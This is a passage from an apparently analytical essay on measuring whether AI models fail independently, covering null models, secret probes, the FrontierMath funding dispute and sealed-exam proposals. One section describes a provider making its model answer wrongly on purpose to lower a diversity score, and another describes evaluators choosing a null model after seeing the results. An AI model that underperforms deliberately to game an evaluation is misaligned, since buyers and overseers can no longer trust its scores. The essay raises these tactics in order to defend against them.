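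This rules out the hypothesis that the programs failed independently on equally difficult cases, but it doesn't show whether the cases varied in difficulty or the programmers thought alike in some deeper way. Knight and Leveson suggested difficulty as one explanation, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had troubled them most. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent common faults. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both.

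Programs can also share a mistake but rarely fail on the same inputs because of it. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the arithmetic has limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight cases. Counting joint failures would therefore barely reveal a similarity that is clear from the code. Knight and Leveson chose to count failures because, operationally, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input".

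Researchers may disagree about why programs share errors. Knight and Leveson concluded that none of the common faults in their experiment came from ambiguities or other defects in the specification. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding systems, gave them the same specification word for word, and traced most of the errors to weaknesses in it. The two sets of programs may have contained different faults. But one explanation attributes the errors to the specification and the other to the programmers, and whoever defines the null model has to decide which of the two counts as similarity.

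### Adding difficulty to the null model

Jo and colleagues reanalysed models' answers from the HELM and HuggingFace leaderboards with a null model in which some questions are harder than others. They took it from item response theory, the method behind MLCommons' plan for retiring prompts. In their version, the probability that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i).$$

Ability $\theta_j$ and the item's sharpness $a_i$ work as in the earlier formula, $d_i$ is lower for harder items, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The fitting procedure estimates all the values together from the table of right and wrong answers, without difficulty labels, so a "hard" item is one that many of these particular models got wrong.

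The excess similarity is the similarity that the fit doesn't predict. For each model and item, Jo and colleagues subtract the predicted probability of a right answer from the result, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They then correlate two models' remainders across all the items. Suppose two models each have an 84% chance of getting an easy question right and a 16% chance of getting a hard one right. If both fail the easy question, their remainders are −0.84 each, with a product of 0.71. If both fail the hard one, their remainders are −0.16 each, with a product of about 0.03, so the shared failure on the easy question counts about 28 times as much.

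The paper compares this null model with three that ignore differences in item difficulty: the baselines of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues, and a version of the same null model that treats all items as equally hard. Under those three, the AI models on both leaderboards looked strongly correlated. Allowing difficulty to vary removed much of the correlation, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

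A slightly negative value isn't evidence of real diversity. The procedure estimates each item's difficulty from the same answers used to calculate the correlation, so the models' remainders on an item roughly cancel out. This pushes the average correlation a little below zero even when the models are independent.

The way Jo and colleagues set up multiple-choice questions also affects the result. They treated each answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing the correct option or by avoiding a wrong one. A wrong option that most models choose becomes a hard item, so their agreement on it no longer counts as excess. That seems right for an option that would tempt any careful reader, but wrong for one that repeats a mistake common in the models' training data, because a diversity test should find that kind of shared failure. The results changed little when they treated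 each question as one item, but that version ignores which wrong answer a model gave.

### The choice of comparison models

The second experiment kept difficulty in the null model and changed which AI models it included. Jo and colleagues began with only OpenAI's models from HELM, which probably share much of their design and training, and found almost no excess correlation among them. As they added other companies' models and repeated the fit, excess correlation appeared among the same OpenAI models.

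They found the same pattern with models they had trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests looked unrelated when compared only with each other, but their similarity appeared after the researchers expanded the comparison to include 15 small neural networks, two simple statistical models and 25 artificial models for which every question was equally hard.

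Suppose 12 near-copies of one model all fail the same 100 of 1,000 questions. An analyst who looks only at these 12 will conclude that 100 questions are impossible and 900 are trivial. These difficulty estimates predict every answer, so the analyst finds no excess similarity among the models.

Now add 12 unrelated models, each of which fails 100 questions at random. About 55% of all 24 models fail each of the original 100 questions, and about 5% fail each of the others. If difficulty were the only thing the models had in common, any two would share about

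$$100 \times 0.55^2 + 900 \times 0.05^2 = 32.5$$

failures. Two of the near-copies share 100, so the analyst can now see that they are alike.

Two of the unrelated models share only about 10 failures, so they appear to differ more than independent models would, even though they are independent. This happens because the near-copies make 100 questions look hard that are not hard for the other models. A provider whose model is independent of its rivals could therefore get a better result than its independence warrants, because the comparison includes many copies of another model.

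Jo and colleagues don't think the HELM results settle whether its models are independent. The models may agree because some questions are hard, or they may be so alike that their shared weaknesses make questions look hard. This similarity is hardest to detect when all the models being compared are nearly identical.

### Why no null model is neutral

A more detailed null model doesn't solve the problem. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model makes the AI models look independent. In their proof, each question has a hidden type that lists exactly which models will fail it. Given the type, every result is certain, and certain results are statistically independent. For $m$ models, the proof needs at most $2^m$ types.

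An analyst can gradually approach this absurd null model without meaning to, by adding abilities. When Jo and colleagues described each AI model with two abilities instead of one, then four, and so on up to 64, the remaining correlations shrank towards zero on both leaderboards. An extra ability might represent something harmless, such as being better at mathematics than at law. It might also represent having learned from a particular body of text, in which case including it explains away the dependence the analyst is trying to detect.

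Their guidelines for evaluators have three steps:

1. Choose a varied, representative set of models and questions, and a set of reasonable null models. Justify these choices by theory about how models behave, including which causes of agreement the null model may explain away.
2. Repeat the analysis with each null model. A conclusion that holds under all of them is defensible.
3. If the conclusions differ, look for an interpretable reason.

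Jo and colleagues applied the third step to the leaderboards by giving each model two abilities. On HELM, the two abilities collapsed into one that closely followed overall accuracy, which leaves open whether the models are too alike. On HuggingFace, the models formed two clusters that accuracy and question type did not explain. The clusters seemed to match shared origins, such as the same contributor or model family. They therefore reject the two-ability model as a baseline for HuggingFace and conclude that some of its models really are too alike.

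I find that conclusion plausible, but the researchers departed somewhat from the first guideline by rejecting a null model after seeing what its second ability measured. An evaluator with a commercial interest could make a similar choice for less innocent reasons.

### Backups and common origins

A hospital that wants a second model as a backup can mostly avoid the problem of defining independence. It needs to know how often both models will fail on its own patients' questions, and it can measure that rate without a null model. A backup that shares half of the first model's failures is equally disappointing whether the questions were hard or the models learned the same error. The hospital can also compare two candidate backups by counting the failures each shares with the first model.

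The joint failure rate depends on the mix of questions. If 80% of the inputs in the earlier two-part example are hard instead of half, it rises from 0.0164 to 0.026. Someone using one model as a backup for another therefore needs probes that represent the inputs the models will face far more than a theory of independence.

Someone investigating whether two models have a common origin needs to know how much more often they fail together than the difficulty of the questions would predict. Sharing an unusual mistake on an easy question is good evidence of copying, whereas sharing failures on questions that every model gets wrong is poor evidence. In extreme cases the choice of null model hardly matters. The near-identical pair on HELM stands out because the average pair gave matching wrong answers far less often, even though it faced the same tempting options.

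*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports results for programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is what a user would want to know. The paper also reports an estimate that voting achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

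The 44% depends on the voting benchmark, a null model that spreads each program's failures evenly over the tests. When Nogueira and colleagues measure overlapping failures, they analyse edge cases separately from ordinary tests because tests differ in difficulty. But the voting benchmark assumes equal difficulty, so part of the missing 56% may come from hard tests rather than similarity between the models. The comparison between groups is more informative, because the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model, and that gap is harder to attribute to the benchmark.

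Other users care whether *every* model fails. If one employer's model wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant can apply elsewhere, unless all the other models reject them too. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. They found that the models are similar, but that systematic exclusion with no recourse is rare. Changing the prompt also changed a single model's predictions somewhat.

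These findings are compatible, because the overlap between pairs is a poor guide to how often all the models fail the same probe. Imagine 50 models that each fail about 100 of 1,000 probes, with every pair sharing about 50 failures. If each model independently fails half the time on the same 200 hard probes, almost certainly no probe will be failed by all 50. But the pairwise figures would be about the same if all 50 failed the same 47 probes and each independently had a 5.6% chance of failing any other.

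A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues is less reassuring. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. Even with 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, which raises the problem of difficulty again. Being rejected by every firm matters to applicants whatever the reason, but the high rate of such rejections doesn't show that the models make the same mistakes.

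### Choosing the null model after seeing the answers

Secret probes keep a provider from preparing for them, but an evaluator can still choose a convenient analysis. Suppose a contract allows two models to fail together at most twice as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. In the running example, the two models share 50 failures. Every null model in the table has the right accuracy, with 100 expected failures per model.

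| Assumed difficulty of the 1,000 probes | Shared failures expected | Observed divided by expected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal: 10% chance of failure | 10 | 5.0 | Fails |
| 500 with a 2% chance, 500 with 18% | 16.4 | 3.0 | Fails |
| 600 with no chance, 400 with 25% | 25 | 2.0 | Just passes |
| 800 with no chance, 200 with 50% | 50 | 1.0 | Passes |

An evaluator could try all four definitions of independence and choose which result to publish without altering any answers. One who wants the provider's business could publish the last, with a sensible-sounding explanation about hard questions, while one who wants a dramatic finding could publish the first. The evaluator can also influence the result by choosing the comparison models, since adding or removing a family of near-copies changes which probes look hard. Outsiders who can't read the probes will struggle to judge whether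 the assumed difficulties are reasonable, so the evaluator should commit to the null model, the comparison models and the threshold before collecting any answers.

Estimating a probe's difficulty is also a problem for secret tests. Two models aren't enough, and even 25 give only a rough estimate. If half of all comparable models would fail a probe, the share that fail in a sample of 25 could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The evaluator could keep the probes secret by using freely downloadable models, but a probe that is hard for those may be easy for the strongest commercial models.

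Downloadable models may also have learned the same mistakes from the same public text, which would make those mistakes look like ordinary difficulty. Human answers are a partial check because they give the evaluator a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models under test. If most qualified people get a probe right and nearly every model gives the same wrong answer, ordinary difficulty is a poor explanation. This wouldn't prove that the errors have a common origin, since people and models can find different things hard for reasons unrelated to training data.

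## Reproducing and checking results from secret probes

If an evaluator keeps its probes secret, everyone else has to trust its results. For example, if it reports that two diagnostic models share half of their failures, a hospital that wants to buy the models can't examine those failures.

### The case against secrecy

Critics object that outsiders can't find wrong answer keys, repeat the test, detect favouritism or contest a verdict.

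Good evidence supports the objection about answer keys. GSM8k was public, so other researchers could correct it. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) reports that Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made equally many errors on the original questions, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. Unless the corrections created many new errors, at least seven-eighths of Claude's recorded failures came from faulty questions. But publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. SWE-bench Verified had been public since 2024 when OpenAI reported its flaws in February 2026.

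Outsiders can't repeat a test if its questions are secret, or if the provider has since changed or withdrawn the commercial model that was tested.

Favouritism is hard to detect because an evaluator can favour a client without falsifying anything. In the earlier example of three equally similar models, an evaluator that keeps only the probes on which A and B fail will make C look like the better backup. Publishing those probes wouldn't reveal the favouritism, because outsiders would also need to know how the evaluator chose them and which others it discarded.

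Providers can contest a verdict more easily than buyers can. A provider that was tested through its ordinary service may have every question in its logs, so it can work out which ones it disputes. Buyers, who will rely on the result, have no record of the questions to check.

### Three ways to repeat a result

Someone who wants to reproduce a result can recalculate it from the stored answers, rerun the same probes on the models, or test the conclusion on new probes of the same design.

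Others can recalculate the results without seeing the questions. The evaluator can publish a table with one row per probe, in shuffled order, that shows only which models were right and which wrong answers matched. Anyone could then recompute error consistency or CAPA and try other null models. With two models, the table reveals only a few counts. With 20, it reveals much more, because a provider with the questions in its logs could run them on its rivals' models, match the pattern of agreement to a row and learn the correct answer. The evaluator should therefore give a table covering many models only to named checkers until it retires the probes. Recalculation can expose arithmetic mistakes and a null model chosen because it gave a convenient result, but it relies on the answer key and the recorded answers being correct.

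Running the same probes again shows whether the recorded answers are genuine and stable. The checker needs either the probes or a sealed computer like the one in the double-blind pilot. Any wrong answer keys will produce the same false failures the second time.

New probes provide the strongest check because mistakes in individual questions don't carry over. The second evaluator needs to know where the first found its questions, how it sampled them and how hard they were, but doesn't need to see them. The two evaluators also have to agree beforehand how far apart their results may be. In the running example, two models fail together on 50 of 1,000 probes, or 5%. A second sample of the same size could differ from that by 1.9 percentage points through chance alone. If a contract's limit equals the true rate, two honest evaluators will reach opposite verdicts about half the time.

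### Private questions and public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and its design public. The content includes the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the formula for the final score. The design is a description of what the test is meant to measure, with evidence that it does.

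They argue for private content using economic theory. If a test draws from hidden questions, its score looks partly random to the provider, and in theoretical models of people who alter themselves to please a classifier, some randomness makes such effort less worthwhile. They want the design to be public because readers otherwise can't tell whether a test of "general intelligence" mostly measures programming.

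They compare five tests. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, comes closest to what they want, and the table shows how the other four differ from it.

| Test | Content | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Live questions confidential | Detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades | Built for people, who can memorise little of it |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Images sealed, often even after the test | Public protocols and error reports, fewer details of the tasks | Outsiders can't inspect the images |
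| Scale AI's SEAL | Undisclosed questions | General methods public, specifics hidden | Scale also sells training data to AI developers |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from users | Open rules and ranking method | Providers can optimise for a known, fixed rating formula |
| Stanford's HELM | Almost all public | Fully documented | Models can train on the questions |

These cases illustrate the proposal but don't test it. Truong and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves and didn't measure whether public design made anyone trust a test more or cheat on it less. NIST, the American standards institute, provides the best precedent for a diversity test because vendors submit their software to it. Most providers of leading language models won't submit their models this way, though the double-blind pilot shows that some might do so inside an enclave.

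The paper is also inconsistent about whether to publish the scoring formula. It counts the formula as content and recommends hiding it in the Chatbot Arena case, but elsewhere it recommends that evaluators publish their scoring methods. Evaluators running a diversity test should publish theirs, because they could otherwise choose a null model that gives the result they want.

Many benchmark developers don't document their designs well anyway. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters*. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

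### Whether a public design helps a provider cheat

A provider that knows the formula but not the probes can't swap selected answers, but it can still make its model fail at random. In the running example, model A has a CAPA of 0.41 with model B and needs 0.30 to win a contract. If A deliberately gives random wrong answers to about 7% of the questions it would have got right, its CAPA falls to 0.30. Its accuracy drops from 90% to 83.5%, and the number of shared failures rises from 50 to about 54. A's diversity score therefore improves even though A has become a slightly worse backup.

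This works because the new errors rarely coincide with B's, so shared errors become a smaller fraction of the total. Keeping the probes secret doesn't prevent it, since the provider can do the same on every question its model receives. Hiding the formula would hardly help, because random errors lower error agreement, error consistency and CAPA. The remedy is to publish the accuracies and the joint failure rate beside the score, and to set limits on those too.

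This kind of cheating lowers a model's accuracy much more under some rules. Suppose the contract allows A and B to fail together at most twice as often as independent models of the same accuracy would if all questions were equally hard. To comply, A would have to replace 23% of its correct answers with wrong ones, reducing its accuracy to 69%.

Truong and colleagues also describe a scheme in which the evaluator announces two sets of weights and then picks one at random, so that participants can't concentrate on a single measure. An evaluator of diversity can get much of the same benefit without hiding anything by requiring a model to pass on several measures.

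Publishing the design becomes dangerous if it includes a program that generates the probes, because a provider could run the program itself. Describing the subject matter is much safer, because a provider that prepares for it may make its model better at the job.

### FrontierMath and the company that paid for it

The research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved just over 25% of them. Epoch had found that earlier models solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Also on 20 December, Epoch acknowledged for the first time that OpenAI had supported the work.

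In the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor on the project complained that many contributors didn't know an AI company was paying for it. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided even emailing about the problems. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that not telling them had been a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train on them.

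Other readers pointed out that OpenAI could use the problems to choose between versions of a model without training on them. They added that nobody could check whether OpenAI kept a promise, even a written one. Besiroglu also mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that this set was still under development and that Epoch hadn't yet verified the 25% score, although he personally believed it.

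Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had their statements and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The agreement had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

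The restriction on sharing is the most serious obstacle to checking the results, because an outside inspector would need permission from one of the companies under test. The unequal access would also distort a diversity test, because models look more different when only one of them has learned from the questions.

There is some evidence that access didn't help OpenAI. In Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, OpenAI had 28 problems with their solutions and Epoch held out 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. Epoch reasonably concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting, but the held-out problems may have been easier. Comparing this gap with that of other companies' models would help to settle this, though 48 problems are too few to reveal a small advantage.

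The answer keys were a bigger problem. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The following month, Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch's own staff found the errors, but this took 19 months, during which outsiders could inspect only a few public samples.

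Models scored higher on the corrected version but ranked similarly, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Faulty problems distort a count of shared failures more than they distort a ranking. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two problems. Five OpenAI models or settings had wrongly lost credit on one or both. A diversity test would have counted some of those correct answers as shared failures.

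Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access in advance, and its benchmark page now discloses OpenAI's role. It also changed the arrangement for a newer set of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch alone owns this set and sells any buyer access to the programs that check solutions. This removes the exclusive access, but OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, and part of Epoch's income still comes from a company whose models it tests.

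### Sealing, freezing and releasing

Cruz and Aji propose an exam for language models that would be secret only until it was over. Adapted slightly, the sequence is:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including the scoring method and the limits on time and tools, and invite people to submit tasks.
2. A committee selects the tasks, locks them in an encrypted archive and publishes a hash of it.
3. Developers freeze their models before anyone reveals a task. They either hand over the model or commit to one version of their online service.
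4. The organisers run every model with the same software.
5. They publish the results, then the tasks, the scoring code and the testing software.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. When the organisers open the archive, anyone can use its hash to check that it is the one they sealed. Anyone testing whether models fail differently should seal their analysis plan, including the rules for discarding probes, in the same archive.

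The hash doesn't prove that the questions are good, or that the evaluator didn't share them with a favoured provider. An evaluator could also seal several archives and open only the most convenient one, so it should register each test publicly under its own number. If it seals each probe separately, an inspector can later pick probes at random, and the evaluator can't substitute better ones. Adding a random string to each probe before sealing it prevents anyone from confirming a guess at its contents.

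In a diversity test, every model has to be frozen before any provider receives a probe. Otherwise, a company that sells two of the models could study the probes sent to the first and adjust the second.

Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few questions to detect whether a service changes during the exam. In a diversity test, the repeats would also show how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again, which is normally the most agreement one could expect between two copies of it.

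Nobody has yet held the proposed exam, and other parts of the proposal don't suit a buyer. The organisers would ask for tasks that are difficult for language models and would hide even the type of task. A buyer needs an estimate for the usual mix of cases within a named type of input, so the evaluator should announce the type and keep only the questions secret. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that a provider's online service could secretly pass questions to another system, and they recommend reporting results from these services separately from results for models the organisers run themselves.

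A mathematics test has already followed parts of this sequence. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) gave AI systems ten problems from mathematicians' own research, then released the problems with the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the logs. The first round had been informal, and according to Harvard Math's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, some answers were almost impossible to check and it was unclear how much people had helped. For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Under the plan in Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch*, mathematicians graded the answers blind.

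The full solutions are much more useful for studying diversity than grades would be, because a reader can look for the same wrong step in two systems' solutions. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some correct AI proofs differed significantly from the human ones, while others resembled a published paper. However, ten problems are too few to estimate how often the systems fail together.

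Releasing probes after they are retired lets everyone inspect the answer keys, but by then the buyer may have signed a contract and the provider may have withdrawn the model. A clean retired pool is also only indirect evidence about the pool that replaced it. The evaluator needs to own the probes or have the right to publish them before promising to release them.

### Inspectors, second evaluators and appeals

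An outside inspector can check keys before release under a confidentiality agreement. The inspector should answer each probe before seeing the key and shouldn't know which models failed it. A random check of 200 out of 1,000 probes that finds no mistakes still can't rule out 13 wrong keys in the pool, which could account for a quarter of the 50 shared failures in the running example. Checking all 50 shared failures first is more efficient. This won't catch a key that marks a common mistake as correct, so the inspector also has to check some of the probes that both models apparently got right. Even a perfect key doesn't show that the probes represent ordinary use, and each inspector is another person who could leak them.

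A second evaluator with its own pool of probes can catch problems that an inspector would miss, such as an unrepresentative sample. But if the two evaluators hire the same question writers, use the same language model to draft their answer keys or depend on the same sponsor, their agreement is weaker evidence because they may share the same errors, as two similar models may. If they disagree, someone still has to inspect both pools to find out why.

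Cruz and Aji also recommend an appeal procedure for errors in scoring or in the testing software. If the organisers corrected a mistake, they would have to disclose it and rerun every model. Appeals are harder to arrange for secret probes, because a provider can't argue about a question without seeing it. The evaluator could show the provider the disputed probes and then retire them, or let an inspector decide the appeal.

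Providers will appeal only against results that hurt them. Suppose a fifth of the probes are debatable, both among those the models pass and among those they fail, so 10 of the 50 shared failures are open to challenge. If a provider gets those 10 removed and nobody challenges the other debatable probes, error consistency falls from 0.44 to 0.39. Removing all the debatable probes would leave it at 0.44. The inspector should therefore apply each ruling to every similar probe and review some probes that nobody has challenged.

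### A result statement for one pair of models

The table shows what an evaluator could publish about one pair of models. The error counts come from the running example, and the models and other details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | On English motor-insurance claims, A and B fail together at most twice as often as independent models of the same accuracy |
| Models | A 4.2, build of 14 October 2026; B 7.0, build of 2 September 2026; both through their providers' public services on default settings |
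| Probe pool | Version 3.1; 1,000 claims drawn at random from those that customers of one insurer filed in 2026; four possible decisions each |
| Exposure history | First use; two companies received the probes on 2–4 November 2026, under contracts against logging that the evaluator can't verify |
| Key inspection | Two outside adjusters checked all shared failures and 100 other probes and corrected three keys; an annex gives the uncorrected results |
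| Random sample | A wrong on 100, B wrong on 100, both wrong on 50; joint failure rate 5.0% (95% interval 3.8–6.5%); same wrong answer on 40 |
| Value as a backup | B fails on 50% of the claims that A fails (40–60%) |
| Null model 1 | All claims equally hard: 10 shared failures expected, 5.0 times as many observed (3.8–6.5) |
| Null model 2 | Difficulty estimated from 40 other models: 25 expected, 2.0 times as many observed (1.5–2.6) |
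| Verdict | Claim not supported, since the plan required it to hold under both null models |
| Adversarial search | 60 valid probes found with three other models; A and B both wrong on 33; not an estimate of the failure rate |
| Commitment | Hash of the probes, keys and analysis plan published on 20 October 2026; release due in November 2027 |
| Conflicts of interest | B's provider paid 40% of the cost and had no access to the probes before the test |
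| Appeals | To an outside panel within 30 days; the evaluator publishes every ruling |
| Expiry | 4 May 2027, or as soon as either provider changes its model |

The intervals for the two null models reflect only the number of shared failures. Those for null model 2 are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in estimating difficulty from 40 other models.

Canada's innovation department, ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as a member of an international network of government AI institutes. In it, ISED advises evaluators to report at least the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. The statement covers all of these. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The statement's interval for the joint failure rate comes from the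 same formula.

ISED wrote its advice for tests of single models. It doesn't ask evaluators to report joint failures, null models, the number of companies that have already received the questions or an expiry date, all of which readers need to interpret a comparison of two models. It recommends keeping a large part of a test set private and sharing different amounts of detail with the public, trusted institutions and developers. ISED says developers may need detailed findings to fix their models. In a diversity test, those details could include the probes and the rival's answers, so the evaluator should instead describe the type of failure and write new examples to illustrate it.

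The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's technical guidance, *Best Practice*, is more specific about records. It tells evaluators to keep complete logs and note which company hosted the model, since the same model can perform differently on different hosts. It also treats writing down the experiments before testing as good practice. Interpreting results is outside its scope, so it doesn't help evaluators decide whether twice the expected number of shared failures is too many.

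The network's rule of thumb for dividing up questions would need changing for a diversity test. As a starting point, the network recommends using 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and settings and only 20–30% for the final result. With 1,000 probes and a joint failure rate of 5%, that would leave 10 to 15 shared failures to analyse. An evaluator that tests both models on the settings customers already use can keep nearly all its probes for the final result.
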